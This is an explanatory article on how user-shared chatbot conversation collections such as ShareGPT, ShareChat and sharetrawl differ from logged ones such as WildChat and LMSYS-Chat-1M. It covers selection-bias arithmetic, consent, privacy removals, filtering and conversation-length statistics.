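# User-shared chatbot conversations and logged usage compared as data

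## Two sources of real conversations and why they differ

The companies that run chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini keep nearly all of their users' conversations private. Researchers who want to read real conversations have two main public sources. A shared collection contains conversations that users chose to publish afterward, usually by creating a public link; examples are ShareGPT and ShareChat. A logged collection contains conversations that a service recorded automatically as they happened, usually with the users' prior consent; the best known are WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M.

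User-shared conversations and logged usage both contain real people asking for things they wanted, but they aren't interchangeable samples of chatbot use. Their contents differ enough for software to tell them apart. Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, trained a classifier to identify which of seven datasets a conversation came from. They gave it only the text users had typed, without the chatbot's replies or telltale markers such as privacy placeholders. It identified the right dataset 53% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing.

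### What a conversation record contains and what it is for

A conversation is one whole exchange between a user and a chatbot. It consists of one or more turns, each made up of a user message and the chatbot's reply. The record holds the messages in order, notes who wrote each one, and usually adds some information about the circumstances. In *ShareChat*, which Yan, Nguyen and colleagues released in December 2025 and later revised, this information can include the time of each turn, the version of the model and the web sources it cited, though not for every platform. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) includes timestamps, the user's country and state, and a scrambled form of the user's internet address, from which a researcher can often work out that several conversations came from the same person. Researchers measure the length of conversations in tokens, the units that a language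 model reads and writes, each often a word or part of a word.

Developers can use such records for fine-tuning, which means training an existing language model further on a smaller set of examples. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a small open model on WildChat and produced a working chatbot. They also held back 14,743 conversations for WildBench, which tests new models on real users' requests. More recently, developers have begun to train models that imitate users, so that they can test a chatbot before real people use it. Suh and Chang found that these simulated users show recognisable traits of the dataset they were trained on.

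Social scientists use the records to study behaviour. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, combined ShareChat and WildChat to study whether people accept a chatbot's answer, ask for evidence or dispute it. When users replied to a claim or recommendation that they could have checked, they asked for evidence or disputed it 30.3% of the time in ShareChat and 25.2% of the time in WildChat. The gap may reflect different chatbots, different users or longer conversations as much as how the conversations were gathered, and Biswas and Lin note that the two collections differ in many ways. A researcher with only one of the collections would have published its figure without knowing that the other gave a different one.

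### Three routes into a dataset

ChatGPT and its competitors let users turn a finished conversation into a web page that anyone with the address can read. Yan and colleagues used such pages to build ShareChat, a dataset of 142,808 conversations from five platforms. Users decide whether to share each conversation knowing how it turned out.

Collections of shared conversations contain chats that users chose to show someone, but not necessarily to publish. Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbot Confessions*, searched about 100,000 shared conversations for private data and found disclosures that put someone's privacy at risk in 8% of them. They note that platforms introduced sharing with little privacy guidance, users had limited awareness of what it did, and search engines then indexed the pages. 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats Readable*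 reports that a researcher found more than 130,000 chats on the Internet Archive, a public library of old web pages. Many of these users may have wanted only to send a link to a colleague or friend.

Users can also agree to be recorded before they send their first message. To gather WildChat, Zhao and colleagues let anyone use chatbots running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models for free on a public website. In return, visitors had to accept a data agreement and then confirm in a second window that the researchers could publish what they typed. Their consent covered everything they then wrote on the site, including the dull and embarrassing parts.

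On the third route, the provider keeps the conversations private and publishes statistics about them. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, ran an automated classifier over a representative sample of conversations on ChatGPT's consumer product. They reported that messages unrelated to work had grown from 53% to more than 70% of use. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that the analysis covered 1.5 million conversations, at a time when the product had 700 million weekly users. No public collection comes near that coverage. However, outsiders cannot read the conversations or sort them in another way. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) raise this objection against all such reports in *How People Use ChatGPT*, a separate work with the same main title.

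*Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes how Anthropic, which makes Claude, loosened this arrangement a little by letting three outside research groups run their own questions on samples of roughly 250,000 conversations each. The groups received only categories and counts. Because they could not check their questions against the private text, they first tested them on WildChat. Some questions that had worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, which Anthropic attributes to WildChat leaning more towards casual and creative requests. This is a report of a practical problem rather than a measurement, but it comes from people who worked with both kinds of data.

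### The selection formula

A little arithmetic makes the effect of each route precise. Sort all conversations with chatbots into kinds: requests for code, homework, jokes, or whatever division suits the question. Let p(x) be the share of kind x among all conversations, and let s(x) be the chance that a user shares a conversation of that kind. The share of kind x in the shared collection is then

p(x)s(x) / Σ p(y)s(y)

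where the sum runs over all kinds y. The top of the fraction is the proportion of all conversations that are of kind x and also become public. The bottom is the proportion that become public whatever their kind.

In an invented example, 2% of a million conversations are striking and the rest are ordinary. Users share 5% of the striking conversations and 0.5% of the ordinary ones, so 1,000 of the 20,000 striking conversations become public, along with 4,900 of the 980,000 ordinary ones. Striking conversations therefore make up about 17% of the 5,900 shared conversations, compared with 2% of all conversations.

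The distortion depends only on the ratio between the two chances of sharing, here ten to one. If users shared both kinds a tenth as often, the collection would shrink to 590 conversations, and striking ones would still make up 17% of it. Collecting more links would help a researcher estimate the 17% more precisely, but it wouldn't bring the estimate closer to the 2%. The distortion disappears only when s(x) is the same for every kind of conversation.

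The collection alone is also not enough to recover p(x). A shared set with 17% striking conversations could also arise if 17% of all use were striking and people shared everything at the same rate. Telling these cases apart requires outside information, such as a provider's statistics or a survey of people who do not share. s(x) is the product of several probabilities. Suh and Chang point out that public sharing may favour particular users, and then particular conversations from each user. A conversation entered ShareChat only if the collectors also found its link in a web archive.

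The same formula applies to logged collections if s(x) is the chance that a person with request x takes it to a service that records conversations. Nobody selects the good conversations afterwards, so a tedious exchange is as certain to be logged as a memorable one, but people still choose which service to use. Zhao and colleagues expect most of WildChat's users to have ties to IT, because the chatbot was hosted on Hugging Face, a site where programmers exchange machine-learning models. They add that the service required no account, and that this anonymity may have drawn people with requests they would avoid making under their own name. To use invented numbers again, if such requests are 1% of all chatbot use, and people are six times as likely to bring them to an anonymous service as they are to bring other requests, they will make up nearly 6% of the log.

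The number of conversations per person also matters. Hicke and Tomlinson found that heavy users dominate WildChat compared with a random sample of conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) cites this finding but still calls WildChat probably the best public dataset, and the two judgements are compatible. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella say that the public collections skew towards technical users, while Anthropic says that they skew towards casual use. Both can be true because the first claim is about the users and the second is about their requests, and technical users may make casual requests.

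Provider records should come closest to an even s(x), at least for questions about that provider's own product, but they still involve selection. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that the pilot left out business customers and anyone who reaches Claude through their own software, and that its sample of coding sessions came only from consumers who had let the company use their data to improve its models. It is also unclear whether p(x) should count all conversations or all use, which is broader. Anthropic (2026) observes in its June report on the economic effects of Claude that sessions increasingly consist of long tasks the model carries out by itself, and that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI, so the gap between the two is growing.

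### Self-selection and the observer effect

Yan and colleagues identify a different bias in each public source. Shared collections such as ShareChat suffer from self-selection, because users decide which of their own conversations to include and probably pick those they consider appropriate or valuable. Monitored collections such as WildChat suffer from the observer effect, because people change what they type when they know someone is recording them. Yan and colleagues write that "neither distribution constitutes a ground truth" and recommend using the two kinds of data together.

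Self-selection is an uneven s(x). The observer effect alters the conversation before any selection takes place. A person who softens a question or leaves out the name of an illness, when they wouldn't have done so in private, changes p(x), the supply of conversations from which the service collects, while a person who takes the question elsewhere changes s(x). Nobody can tell from the log alone which of these happened.

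Yan and colleagues interpret ShareChat's longer replies and low flag rate as signs of self-selection. The flag rate is the share of messages that an automatic classifier marks as harmful or sexual. WildChat's flag rate for user messages is about twice ShareChat's, but the rate for LMSYS-Chat-1M, which is also a logged collection, is close to ShareChat's. Logged collections therefore don't consistently have higher flag rates than shared ones. WildChat's higher rate may have more to do with its visitors being anonymous than with people's reluctance to share such conversations.

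*The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a study of people who use chatbots as companions, measures more directly how people who share their conversations differ from those who don't. Survey participants could donate their chat logs after reviewing them and removing anything sensitive. Compared with participants who gave no logs, the 237 donors were more often single, had used the chatbot for longer and told it more about themselves. The researchers could make this comparison only because they had survey answers from both groups, whereas the makers of a collection of shared conversations have no information about users who never shared one. However, donating logs to researchers differs from posting a link, and people who post links may differ from other users in other ways.

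Roy Chowdhury and Garimella paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to upload their complete ChatGPT histories, 202,590 conversations in all. They argue that such donations avoid both the unusual interface of the logged collections and the self-selection of the shared ones. Collecting complete histories does largely prevent donors from picking individual conversations, but people still choose whether to donate. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella acknowledge that their sample consists of people who do paid piecework online, two thirds of them men.

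The best evidence for an observer effect in chatbot use comes from people who share an account. Song, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Look, But I Know You Do*, surveyed 245 people in Korea who share a chatbot subscription and interviewed 36. Participants changed their tone and choice of words merely because a co-user might look. Some deleted their chats, and one kept personal questions for a separate free account. Others left chats in view to appear diligent or expert. These co-users, who could open the same chat history, ranged from partners, siblings and colleagues to strangers with no direct way of contacting one another. A researcher who may one day read an anonymous log probably influences users less than any of these co-users, and we cannot tell from the interviews how much of the effect remains in WildChat.

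Recording may not have restrained WildChat's users much. Yan and colleagues expect people to behave in a more socially desirable way when they are observed, yet WildChat contains more socially undesirable content than the shared collection. Either its users soon forgot they were being recorded, or the appeal of a free and anonymous service outweighed any restraint the recording caused. Observation can also affect shared conversations, because someone who opens a chat in order to post the result is writing for an audience from the first message.

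Datasets from the same kind of source can also differ a great deal. When Suh and Chang's classifier had to choose between only two datasets, it distinguished ShareGPT from ShareChat with 86.8% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, although both consist of conversations that users chose to share. ShareGPT contains ChatGPT conversations from a single sharing site, while ShareChat covers five platforms and runs to October 2025.

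## How each collection was gathered and what was removed

Part of the difference between ShareGPT and ShareChat may come from how their collectors found the conversations. Before comparing figures from any collection, it therefore helps to know who decided to share or log each conversation, what that person knew at the time, where the collectors found the record, and what they deleted or altered before releasing it. The paper or download page that introduced the dataset usually has these details, but later researchers tend to reduce them to a word such as "natural" or "unfiltered".

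### From shared link to dataset

ShareGPT began as a browser extension when ChatGPT had no share button of its own. Users clicked a button in the extension to publish a conversation on a public website and get a link to it. Other people downloaded these pages in bulk through the site's programming interface until the site closed it. Enthusiasts are probably overrepresented because users had to install the extension first. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) add in *Bowling with ChatGPT* that the pages are isolated exchanges, so nobody can follow one person's use over time.

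Several copies of ShareGPT circulate. Zhao and colleagues compared WildChat with a copy containing 94,145 conversations, and other copies contain about 52,000 and about 90,000. Developers, including those of Vicuna, an early open chatbot, have also cleaned the data in their own ways before training on it. The name ShareGPT alone therefore doesn't identify which version researchers used.

Yan and colleagues built ShareChat by searching the Internet Archive for addresses that begin the way a chatbot's share links do. There was no central site to download from, and monitoring X, Reddit, Discord and the other places where people post these links would have been impractical. A program then opened each page in an automated browser, expanded panels that hid content such as Claude's reasoning, and saved the result. The conversations run from April 2023 to October 2025, though the period differs by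 platform. Of the 142,808 conversations, 102,740 came from ChatGPT, 17,305 from Perplexity, 14,415 from Grok, 7,402 from Gemini and 946 from Claude.

*sharetrawl* (2026) is an extension of ShareChat that its maintainers update every week. By 9 September 2026 it held 244,484 conversations from nine platforms: ShareChat's five and the newer services Manus, Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi. The maintainers look for links in web archives, in code repositories such as GitHub, in the records of services that scan web pages for security threats, in public WeChat articles, and on social networks and forums including Reddit, Bluesky and Hacker News. Anyone can also submit a link through a form.

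The sharetrawl maintainers took 75,226 of their addresses, or 31%, from ShareChat's list. The two collections therefore overlap heavily, so finding the same result in both is not really independent confirmation. The maintainers date each conversation by when it took place or when they captured it, whichever is earlier. If only the capture date exists, an old conversation counts as recent. They date 104,778 conversations to 2026, and some of these could be older.

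### Discovery as a second selection

Searching for links adds a second selection to the user's own. The selection formula therefore needs another factor besides p(x) and s(x). Let d(x) be the chance that the collectors find the link to a conversation of kind x once it exists. The share of kind x in the finished collection is then

p(x)s(x)d(x) / Σ p(y)s(y)d(y)

In the earlier invented example, users shared 1,000 striking conversations and 4,900 ordinary ones. Suppose people repost links to striking conversations more often, so an archive holds 30% of those links but only 10% of the links to ordinary conversations. The collectors would then find 300 striking conversations and 490 ordinary ones. Striking conversations, which made up 2% of all use and 17% of what users shared, would make up 38% of the dataset.

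The way shared links are found doesn't have to favour striking conversations. A search of code repositories finds links that programmers left in their projects, perhaps to document where a piece of code came from, and these conversations may be very dull. Selection at this stage probably affected ShareGPT less than ShareChat, because ShareGPT's collectors could download from the one site that hosted all the pages.

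Comparing the platform mix in ShareChat and sharetrawl gives some idea of how much the search method affects what is collected. ChatGPT accounts for 72% of ShareChat but 47% of sharetrawl, while Grok accounts for 10% and 33%, and Claude for 0.7% and 3.2%. Part of the difference may reflect a real change in use, since sharetrawl covers most of 2026 and ShareChat stops in October 2025. But sharetrawl's maintainers attribute its mix to what they can discover rather than to each platform's share of use, and neither set of percentages is a reliable measure of market share.

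sharetrawl does allow a partial check. For 154,392 of the 243,997 conversations that the maintainers scored for harm, they recorded which search found the link. A researcher could compare the conversations found in code repositories with those found on forums, and a result that held for both would be less likely to come from the search. The record is missing for the links that they discovered earliest, so the check doesn't extend to the whole collection. With ShareChat it is impossible, because every link came from the same archive.

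### What the people who shared links knew

Mollaeefar and colleagues describe users with limited awareness, some of whom did not know that anyone would preserve their links. For a while, ChatGPT had a setting that let search engines list a shared conversation. OpenAI withdrew it in the summer of 2025, after private conversations had turned up in search results. This removed one way for strangers to find new links but did not affect copies that archives and researchers already held. ShareChat contains conversations from both before and after the change.

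Users who regret sharing a conversation can ask sharetrawl's maintainers to remove it. The maintainers then leave it out of the next weekly release and erase the dataset's earlier versions. They also publish a scrambled list of every link that has ever been in the dataset, so people can check for their own without downloading the dataset. These measures only help people who have heard of sharetrawl and still have their link.

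Removals can change a dataset without changing its name. The version a researcher analysed may no longer be publicly available, so a paper that uses sharetrawl should give the date of the release it used.

### How WildChat recorded its visitors

Logged collections are recorded directly from a chatbot, so their makers don't have to find shared links. The two chatbots behind WildChat ran on Hugging Face from April 2023, and the first full release covers conversations up to 1 May 2024. Visitors had to accept an agreement that described what Zhao and colleagues would collect, including technical details of the visitor's device. It also allowed them to use the data for research and product development and to keep it as long as necessary. A second window dealt only with publication, and *AI Fiction in the Wild* reproduces its wording: "By clicking OK, I agree that my data may be published or shared."

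These visitors were therefore better informed than most people who create a share link. However, they used the model behind ChatGPT, not the ChatGPT product. Ai2, the research institute that publishes WildChat, notes that GPT-4 might call itself GPT-3 on this service, although it named its version correctly in ChatGPT. Ai2 suggests this is because the ChatGPT website gives the model hidden instructions. If so, other replies in the dataset may also differ from those that ChatGPT users received.

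The service stored each turn separately, so Zhao and colleagues reconstructed the conversations by joining 2,713,695 turns. They matched the earlier text, the visitor's internet address and the details that the browser sends, loosening the match where necessary because some addresses changed mid-conversation. A matching error could split one conversation into two. They also estimated the number of users, 204,736, by counting addresses, so an office that shares one address counts as a single user, while someone whose address keeps changing counts as several.

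Zhao and colleagues expect the visitors to include IT workers and people seeking anonymity. Members of several Reddit forums may also be overrepresented, because people posted the link there. Other visitors may have come because they had no easy access to ChatGPT, which OpenAI did not offer in Russia, mainland China or Hong Kong at the time. Internet addresses in those three places account for 30% of the data, compared with 22% for the United States.

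The team suspended the GPT-4 chatbot from July to October 2023 for budget reasons. GPT-4 models produced about 24% of the conversations over the whole period and GPT-3.5 models the rest, but the proportion varies widely from month to month. An apparent change in users' behaviour over time may therefore reflect which chatbot was available.

The service kept running after the first release. The extended version, WildChat-4.8M, runs to 31 July 2025, according to *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), which studies the dataset's 37,845 conversations from Australian internet addresses. Karnam and colleagues count 4,743,336 conversations in the extended version. In a paper, the name "WildChat" alone may therefore refer to either version, and the extended one is more than four times as large.

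### How LMSYS-Chat-1M recorded its visitors

*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations gathered between April and August 2023 on a website that let people use 25 language models. Like WildChat's service, the site was free and required no registration. Visitors had to accept terms of use that allowed the team to release their conversations, but they saw no second window about publication. Since many people accept terms without reading them, these visitors may have been less aware of being recorded than WildChat's were.

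Visitors to the site could chat with a single model, compare two models they had picked, or compare two anonymous models the site picked at random. To keep people coming back, Zheng and colleagues turned the comparisons into a kind of game, called Chatbot Arena, and regularly published a ranking of the models. They say most of their users were hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), a study of hostility in these conversations, therefore treats them as evaluation sessions in which people probe and compare models.

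LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat are both logged collections, but they have different biases. A visitor to the LMSYS site who types a riddle to see which model gets it wrong doesn't need the answer. The same riddle might appear in WildChat, but its visitors had an additional reason to bring real tasks, because the site gave them free access to a model that OpenAI charged for.

The conversations are also spread unevenly across the 25 models. Vicuna was the default, and its 13-billion-parameter version alone accounts for 490,712 conversations, almost half of the total. GPT-4 accounts for 7,304 and Claude 2 for 2,241. Researchers can use all one million conversations to study how people phrase requests, but far fewer contain replies good enough to train on, and those all come from models that are more than three years old.

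The release stores only complete exchanges, so *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* reports the same number of user messages and replies in the English part of the data, 1,498,473 of each. If a visitor's last message got no answer, perhaps because the model failed or the visitor closed the page, that message is presumably missing. The dataset is therefore poorly suited to studying how people abandon conversations.

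### ShareLM as a mixed case

Some collections combine sharing and logging. Users of the ShareLM browser plugin agree to contribute their chatbot conversations, which the plugin records on the sites it supports. They can delete any conversations they want to keep private before the plugin sends the rest to the researchers.

ShareLM users know they are being recorded while they type, so there may be an observer effect, and they can remove conversations afterwards, so there is some self-selection. Conversations stay in ShareLM unless users remove them, whereas users of share links must choose to make each conversation public. Dull conversations are therefore probably more likely to survive in ShareLM, since few people would bother to delete them. Embarrassing ones are as likely to be missing as they are from a shared collection. Yan and colleagues accurately count ShareLM as an opt-in source,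 but that label leaves out users' later choice to remove conversations.

### What "unfiltered" leaves out

Every collection here whose makers describe its preparation had material removed before release. Researchers often call logged data "unfiltered" or "raw", but they usually mean that nobody picked out the good conversations. In that sense, the description fits WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. Zheng and colleagues deliberately kept duplicate, low-quality and unsafe conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

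Zhao and colleagues first removed personal data, including names, phone numbers, email addresses, credit card numbers and web addresses, using their own rules and Presidio, a Microsoft program that detects personal information. They list ten languages in which they did this, but the conversations contain at least 68, so personal data may be less well protected in the others. Yan and colleagues also used Presidio for ShareChat and then had a language model check the results. Because of these removals, both datasets will understate how much people tell chatbots about themselves and are unsuitable for studying the links that users paste into their messages.

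Zheng and colleagues describe their text as raw and unprocessed, then say that they tried to remove conversations containing personal information. The released files mark which conversations have had personal data redacted, which implies that the team masked details in some conversations instead of deleting them. People give their names more often when asking for help with a letter or a CV than when asking for a poem, so if the team deleted whole conversations that contained names, it also reduced the share of letters and CVs.

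sharetrawl's maintainers took the opposite course. They warn that the conversations contain personal information, and they describe no step that removes it. Access is by individual approval, and applicants must promise not to identify anyone. The maintainers also captured most of the pages on ShareChat's list again instead of copying ShareChat's text. A name that Yan and colleagues masked may therefore appear in full in sharetrawl.

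Researchers also remove conversations that they want to use for something else. Zhao and colleagues withheld 14,743 of their 1,054,528 conversations for a test called WildBench. These are only 1.4% of the total, but they don't seem to be a random sample. The released data contain 2,639,415 turns, which leaves 74,280 for the withheld conversations if every recorded turn belongs to one group or the other. That would be about five turns each, twice the average in the released data. Withholding them has a tiny effect on overall figures, but the effect might be larger for a study of long and demanding conversations, because those may be the ones that went into the test.

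One version of WildChat-4.8M leaves out the conversations that automatic classifiers flagged as toxic. This probably explains why Yan and colleagues give 3,199,860 conversations for WildChat, while Karnam and colleagues give 4,743,336. If so, the filtered version lacks about a third of the data. A researcher who used it to measure how often conversations were flagged would find almost none and might wrongly conclude that toxic conversations were rare in WildChat.

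Even sharetrawl, which its maintainers advertise as including toxic output, excludes child sexual abuse material. An automatic screen checks for it before each weekly release. Conversations are also left out if the screening model refuses to judge them or the check does not finish. This is the right way to set up such a screen, though it may exclude a few harmless conversations.

Later researchers add further filters. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) introduces WildChat as unfiltered conversations across the full range of how people use AI, but keeps only the 478,498 of its 1,039,785 conversations that are in English. It then drops conversations that ended in an immediate refusal and those labelled explicit, adversarial (mostly attempts to get round a model's safety rules) or too unclear to classify, and draws 100,000 from the rest. These filters suit a study of how ordinary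 help goes wrong, but the resulting percentages apply to English conversations in which the chatbot tried to help with an acceptable request, rather than to the full range of AI use.

### Filters in provider statistics and the AI Observatory

Companies also filter their data, and outsiders have fewer ways to see the effect. For its large study of ChatGPT, OpenAI sampled messages from logged-in adults who had not opted out of having their conversations used for training, Sherwood News reports. People who opt out may well have the most confidential requests. Anthropic gives more detail about the pilot in which outside groups studied Claude's traffic. It redacted or removed results that described how users got round its safeguards, and gave the groups a brief reason each time. This affected 1.9% of the categories Anthropic reviewed for the Stanford group, covering 4.28% of conversations, and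 3.33% of the categories for the Oxford group, covering 3.85% of conversations.

The filters a company applies before analysis could matter more. *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, an August 2026 article by Guo in MIT Technology Review, describes a project to examine company reports from outside. Anka Reuel of Stanford, who leads the project with Shayne Longpre, told Guo that no independent source exists to corroborate what the companies publish. Their AI Observatory combines seven datasets of conversations that researchers had collected with users' consent. It contains 24,521 conversations (85,633 turns) from 2023 to 2025, covering 5,000 users and 52 models.

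According to accounts of the project, applying Anthropic's method to the Observatory's broader set would drop nearly 48% of the conversations. This doesn't mean that Anthropic ignores half of what people do with Claude, because the Observatory's conversations come from many chatbots and from people whom seven research teams recruited in different ways, and the kinds of request that the method excludes may be much more common there than in Claude's own traffic. But if a researcher compares a percentage from an Anthropic report with one from a public collection without applying the same filter to both, the filter alone could account for a large difference.

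The Observatory's figures also depend on its sources. Guo quotes Longpre saying that no single company report tells the whole story, and combining seven datasets reduces the influence of any one service. But it doesn't remove a bias they share, because all seven leave out people who would never consent to let researchers read their conversations.

### Donated histories

Researchers can also ask people to donate their complete histories, as Roy Chowdhury and Garimella did. Karnam and colleagues recruited 300 ChatGPT users through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants used their right of access under Article 15 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, to get a copy of their data from OpenAI, then uploaded it to the researchers' website. Each received $5 for their conversations, $2 for a survey and small sums for optional extras such as uploaded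 files. The researchers did not collect the file with names and contact details. The dataset, InVivoGPT, contains 138,231 conversations with 825,672 turns, from December 2022 to January 2026.

Participants had presumably held nearly all of these conversations before they heard of the study, so knowing about it can't have changed what they typed in them. However, the researchers would not know if someone had deleted a few chats before asking OpenAI for the file.

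The selection of participants is a bigger problem, because they needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, which excludes occasional ChatGPT users. Men made up 61% of the group, half of the participants lived in the United States, 30% paid for a subscription, and only four people were 65 or older. Karnam and colleagues also found that only 837 of WildChat's 2.6 million users met the same two conditions.

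Karnam and colleagues compared their participants with 300 of those 837. The two groups had similar numbers of conversations, but InVivoGPT had more than twice as many turns. They take this as a sign that their data capture more continuous and in-depth use, and they are probably partly right. However, WildChat identifies users mainly by internet address, and an address with hundreds of conversations may belong to an office or a school rather than one person. People may also have used a free public chatbot for quick questions and kept longer work for an account that saved their history.

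The files from OpenAI include a list of the conversations that the user has shared with others, which participants could donate for an extra dollar. With this list and the full history, a researcher could compare the conversations a person shared with the ones they kept private, and so estimate s(x), at least for heavy users who sell their data. This would be the most useful single measurement for work with shared conversations. With ShareChat alone, a researcher can only guess at s(x).

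Karnam and colleagues keep the InVivoGPT histories on secure servers, share them with nobody, and will delete them within three years of finishing the project. These restrictions are reasonable for such intimate data, but they prevent others from checking the results against the text. Researchers raise the same objection to company reports. Results from one part of the dataset also may not hold for the rest. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), a study of the memories ChatGPT stores about its users, analyses 80 of the participants. About a third of the 80 live in the United States, compared with half of all 300.

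Other donation projects are larger. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected histories in four countries, covering December 2022 to February 2026, along with each donor's age and gender, which no shared or logged collection includes. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) uses ChatGPT and Gemini histories from 2,626 people in the United States, recruited and paid by the company Measure Protocol. These histories contain more than 1.1 million user messages from July to October 2025. The study splits sessions of more than ten messages wherever the wording of a user's messages suggests a change of topic, so what it counts as a conversation is often only part of one. Its conversation counts and per-conversation averages therefore aren't comparable with those of the other collections.

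Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* follows a panel of 73,852 people in the United States who shared their ChatGPT conversations with researchers from July 2025 to June 2026. Its published figures cover 3.4 million conversations by 65,689 adults. As with a company's report, the public sees only totals. People who gave InVivoGPT their old conversations can't have written them for the researchers. If the Rutgers panel members joined before most of their conversations took place, the observer effect could return, since they could have been typing with the panel in mind. They probably thought about it less as the months went by.

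The table sets out the main collections by route, period, size and removals.

| Collection | Route | Period | Conversations | Removed or withheld | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | Users published pages with a browser extension; others downloaded them | 2022–2023 | About 52,000, about 90,000 or 94,145, depending on the copy | Differs between copies | Zhao and colleagues for the largest copy |
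| ShareChat | Share links in the Internet Archive | Apr 2023–Oct 2025 | 142,808 | Personal data | Yan and colleagues |
| sharetrawl | Share links from archives, code search, forums and other sources | 2022–Sept 2026, updated weekly | 244,484 | Child sexual abuse material; conversations on request | *sharetrawl* |
| WildChat, first full release | Free chatbots, two-step consent | Apr 2023–May 2024 | 1,039,785 | Personal data; 14,743 conversations for a test | Zhao and colleagues |
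| WildChat-4.8M | Same service, longer period | Apr 2023–July 2025 | 4,743,336 | Flagged conversations, in the non-toxic version | Karnam and colleagues; *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Free site with 25 models, terms of use | Apr–Aug 2023 | 1,000,000 | Personal data | Zheng and colleagues |
| AI Observatory | Seven existing datasets combined | 2023–2025 | 24,521 | Depends on the seven sources | Guo |
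| InVivoGPT | Paid donation of full ChatGPT histories | Dec 2022–Jan 2026 | 138,231 | Profile file not collected; no public release | Karnam and colleagues |

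## Comparing length and number of turns

On average, shared conversations have more turns than logged ones, but they don't always contain more text. The table gives the averages published by Zhao and colleagues for ShareGPT, LMSYS-Chat-1M and the first version of WildChat, and by Yan and colleagues for ShareChat and the later version of WildChat. Both teams divided the text into tokens with the tokenizer of Llama 2, an open model from 2023. The figures in parentheses are standard deviations, which measure how widely individual messages vary around the average.

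| Collection | Route | Turns per conversation | User tokens per turn | Chatbot tokens per turn | Tokens per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | Shared | 3.51 | 94 (626) | 348 (270) | 1,555 |
| ShareChat | Shared | 4.62 | 135 (1,821) | 1,115 (1,765) | 5,777 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Logged | 2.02 | 70 (143) | 216 (1,858) | 577 |
| WildChat, first full release | Logged | 2.54 | 296 (1,609) | 441 (411) | 1,872 |
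| WildChat, later version | Logged | 1.61 | 1,993 (8,800) | 520 (not given) | 4,046 |

### Tokens per conversation

The last column follows from the other three, provided that the token averages are per turn and not per conversation. The original column headings leave this open. However, Zheng and colleagues report 69.5 tokens per prompt and 214.5 per response for LMSYS-Chat-1M, almost exactly the 69.83 and 215.71 that Zhao and colleagues give, so the averages must be per turn. For ShareGPT, the calculation is then

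3.51 × (94.46 + 348.45) ≈ 1,555 tokens per conversation.

This is exact if the teams averaged over all turns in a collection, and only approximate if they averaged within each conversation first.

ShareGPT's conversations have about one more turn than those in the first WildChat dataset but 17% less text, because ShareGPT's users entered less. They typed or pasted about 332 tokens per conversation, compared with about 751 for WildChat's users, while the chatbots wrote similar amounts, 1,223 tokens in ShareGPT and 1,121 in WildChat.

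ShareChat's conversations contain more text than those in the later WildChat, but chatbots wrote 89% of it, whereas users wrote 79% of the text in the later WildChat. Researchers would therefore find more material on long requests in the later WildChat and more on long answers in ShareChat.

### What the averages hide

A few very long messages pull the averages up. In ShareGPT, the standard deviation of user message length is more than six times the average. Since lengths can't be negative, most messages must be short and a few very long. For example, 99 messages of 40 tokens and one of 6,000 have an average of about 100 and a standard deviation of about 590, close to ShareGPT's figures.

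The median, the middle value when all messages are sorted by length, describes a typical message better than the average does. *Denoising Surface* (2026), a study of the cost of running language models, found a median prompt of 42 tokens in both ShareGPT and LMSYS-Chat-1M, although the averages were 208 and 100. Typical prompts are therefore equally long in ShareGPT, the shared collection, and LMSYS-Chat-1M, the logged one. ShareGPT's average is higher because it has more of the rare, very long prompts.

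The number of turns is skewed in the same way. Yan and colleagues found a median of two turns in ShareChat and one in both LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. In the first version of WildChat, about 41% of conversations had more than one turn and 3.7% had more than ten. Within ShareChat, the median is two for ChatGPT and Claude but one for Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. At least half of the shared Gemini conversations therefore consist of one question and one answer, even though Gemini's average is 4.92 turns.

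Filtering can also change the number of turns. Yan and colleagues probably used the version of WildChat without flagged conversations. Longer conversations are more likely to contain something that a classifier flags, so removing flagged conversations removes long ones more often. This may explain part of the drop from 2.54 turns to 1.61.

Developers also split conversations for training. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on WildChat, they split every conversation longer than 2,048 tokens into several. Splitting a twelve-turn conversation into three conversations of four turns lowers the average number of turns without losing any text. At the same limit, a ShareChat conversation of average length would become three. Some engineers' scripts also count each message, rather than each exchange, as a turn, which doubles the count.

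Figures for the same collection can vary widely with the tokenizer, copy and sample used. The average ShareGPT prompt has 94 tokens according to Zhao and colleagues and 208 according to *Denoising Surface*. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) reports about 262, based on 500 conversations from a copy cut at 2,048 tokens, and *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026) reports 267, based on only the first exchange of each conversation. Opening messages are probably longer than later ones, because users explain the task first and then write things like "make it shorter". If the first message has 267 tokens and the user writes 332 in the whole conversation, the user's remaining two or three messages average about 26 tokens each. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different copies and tokenizers.

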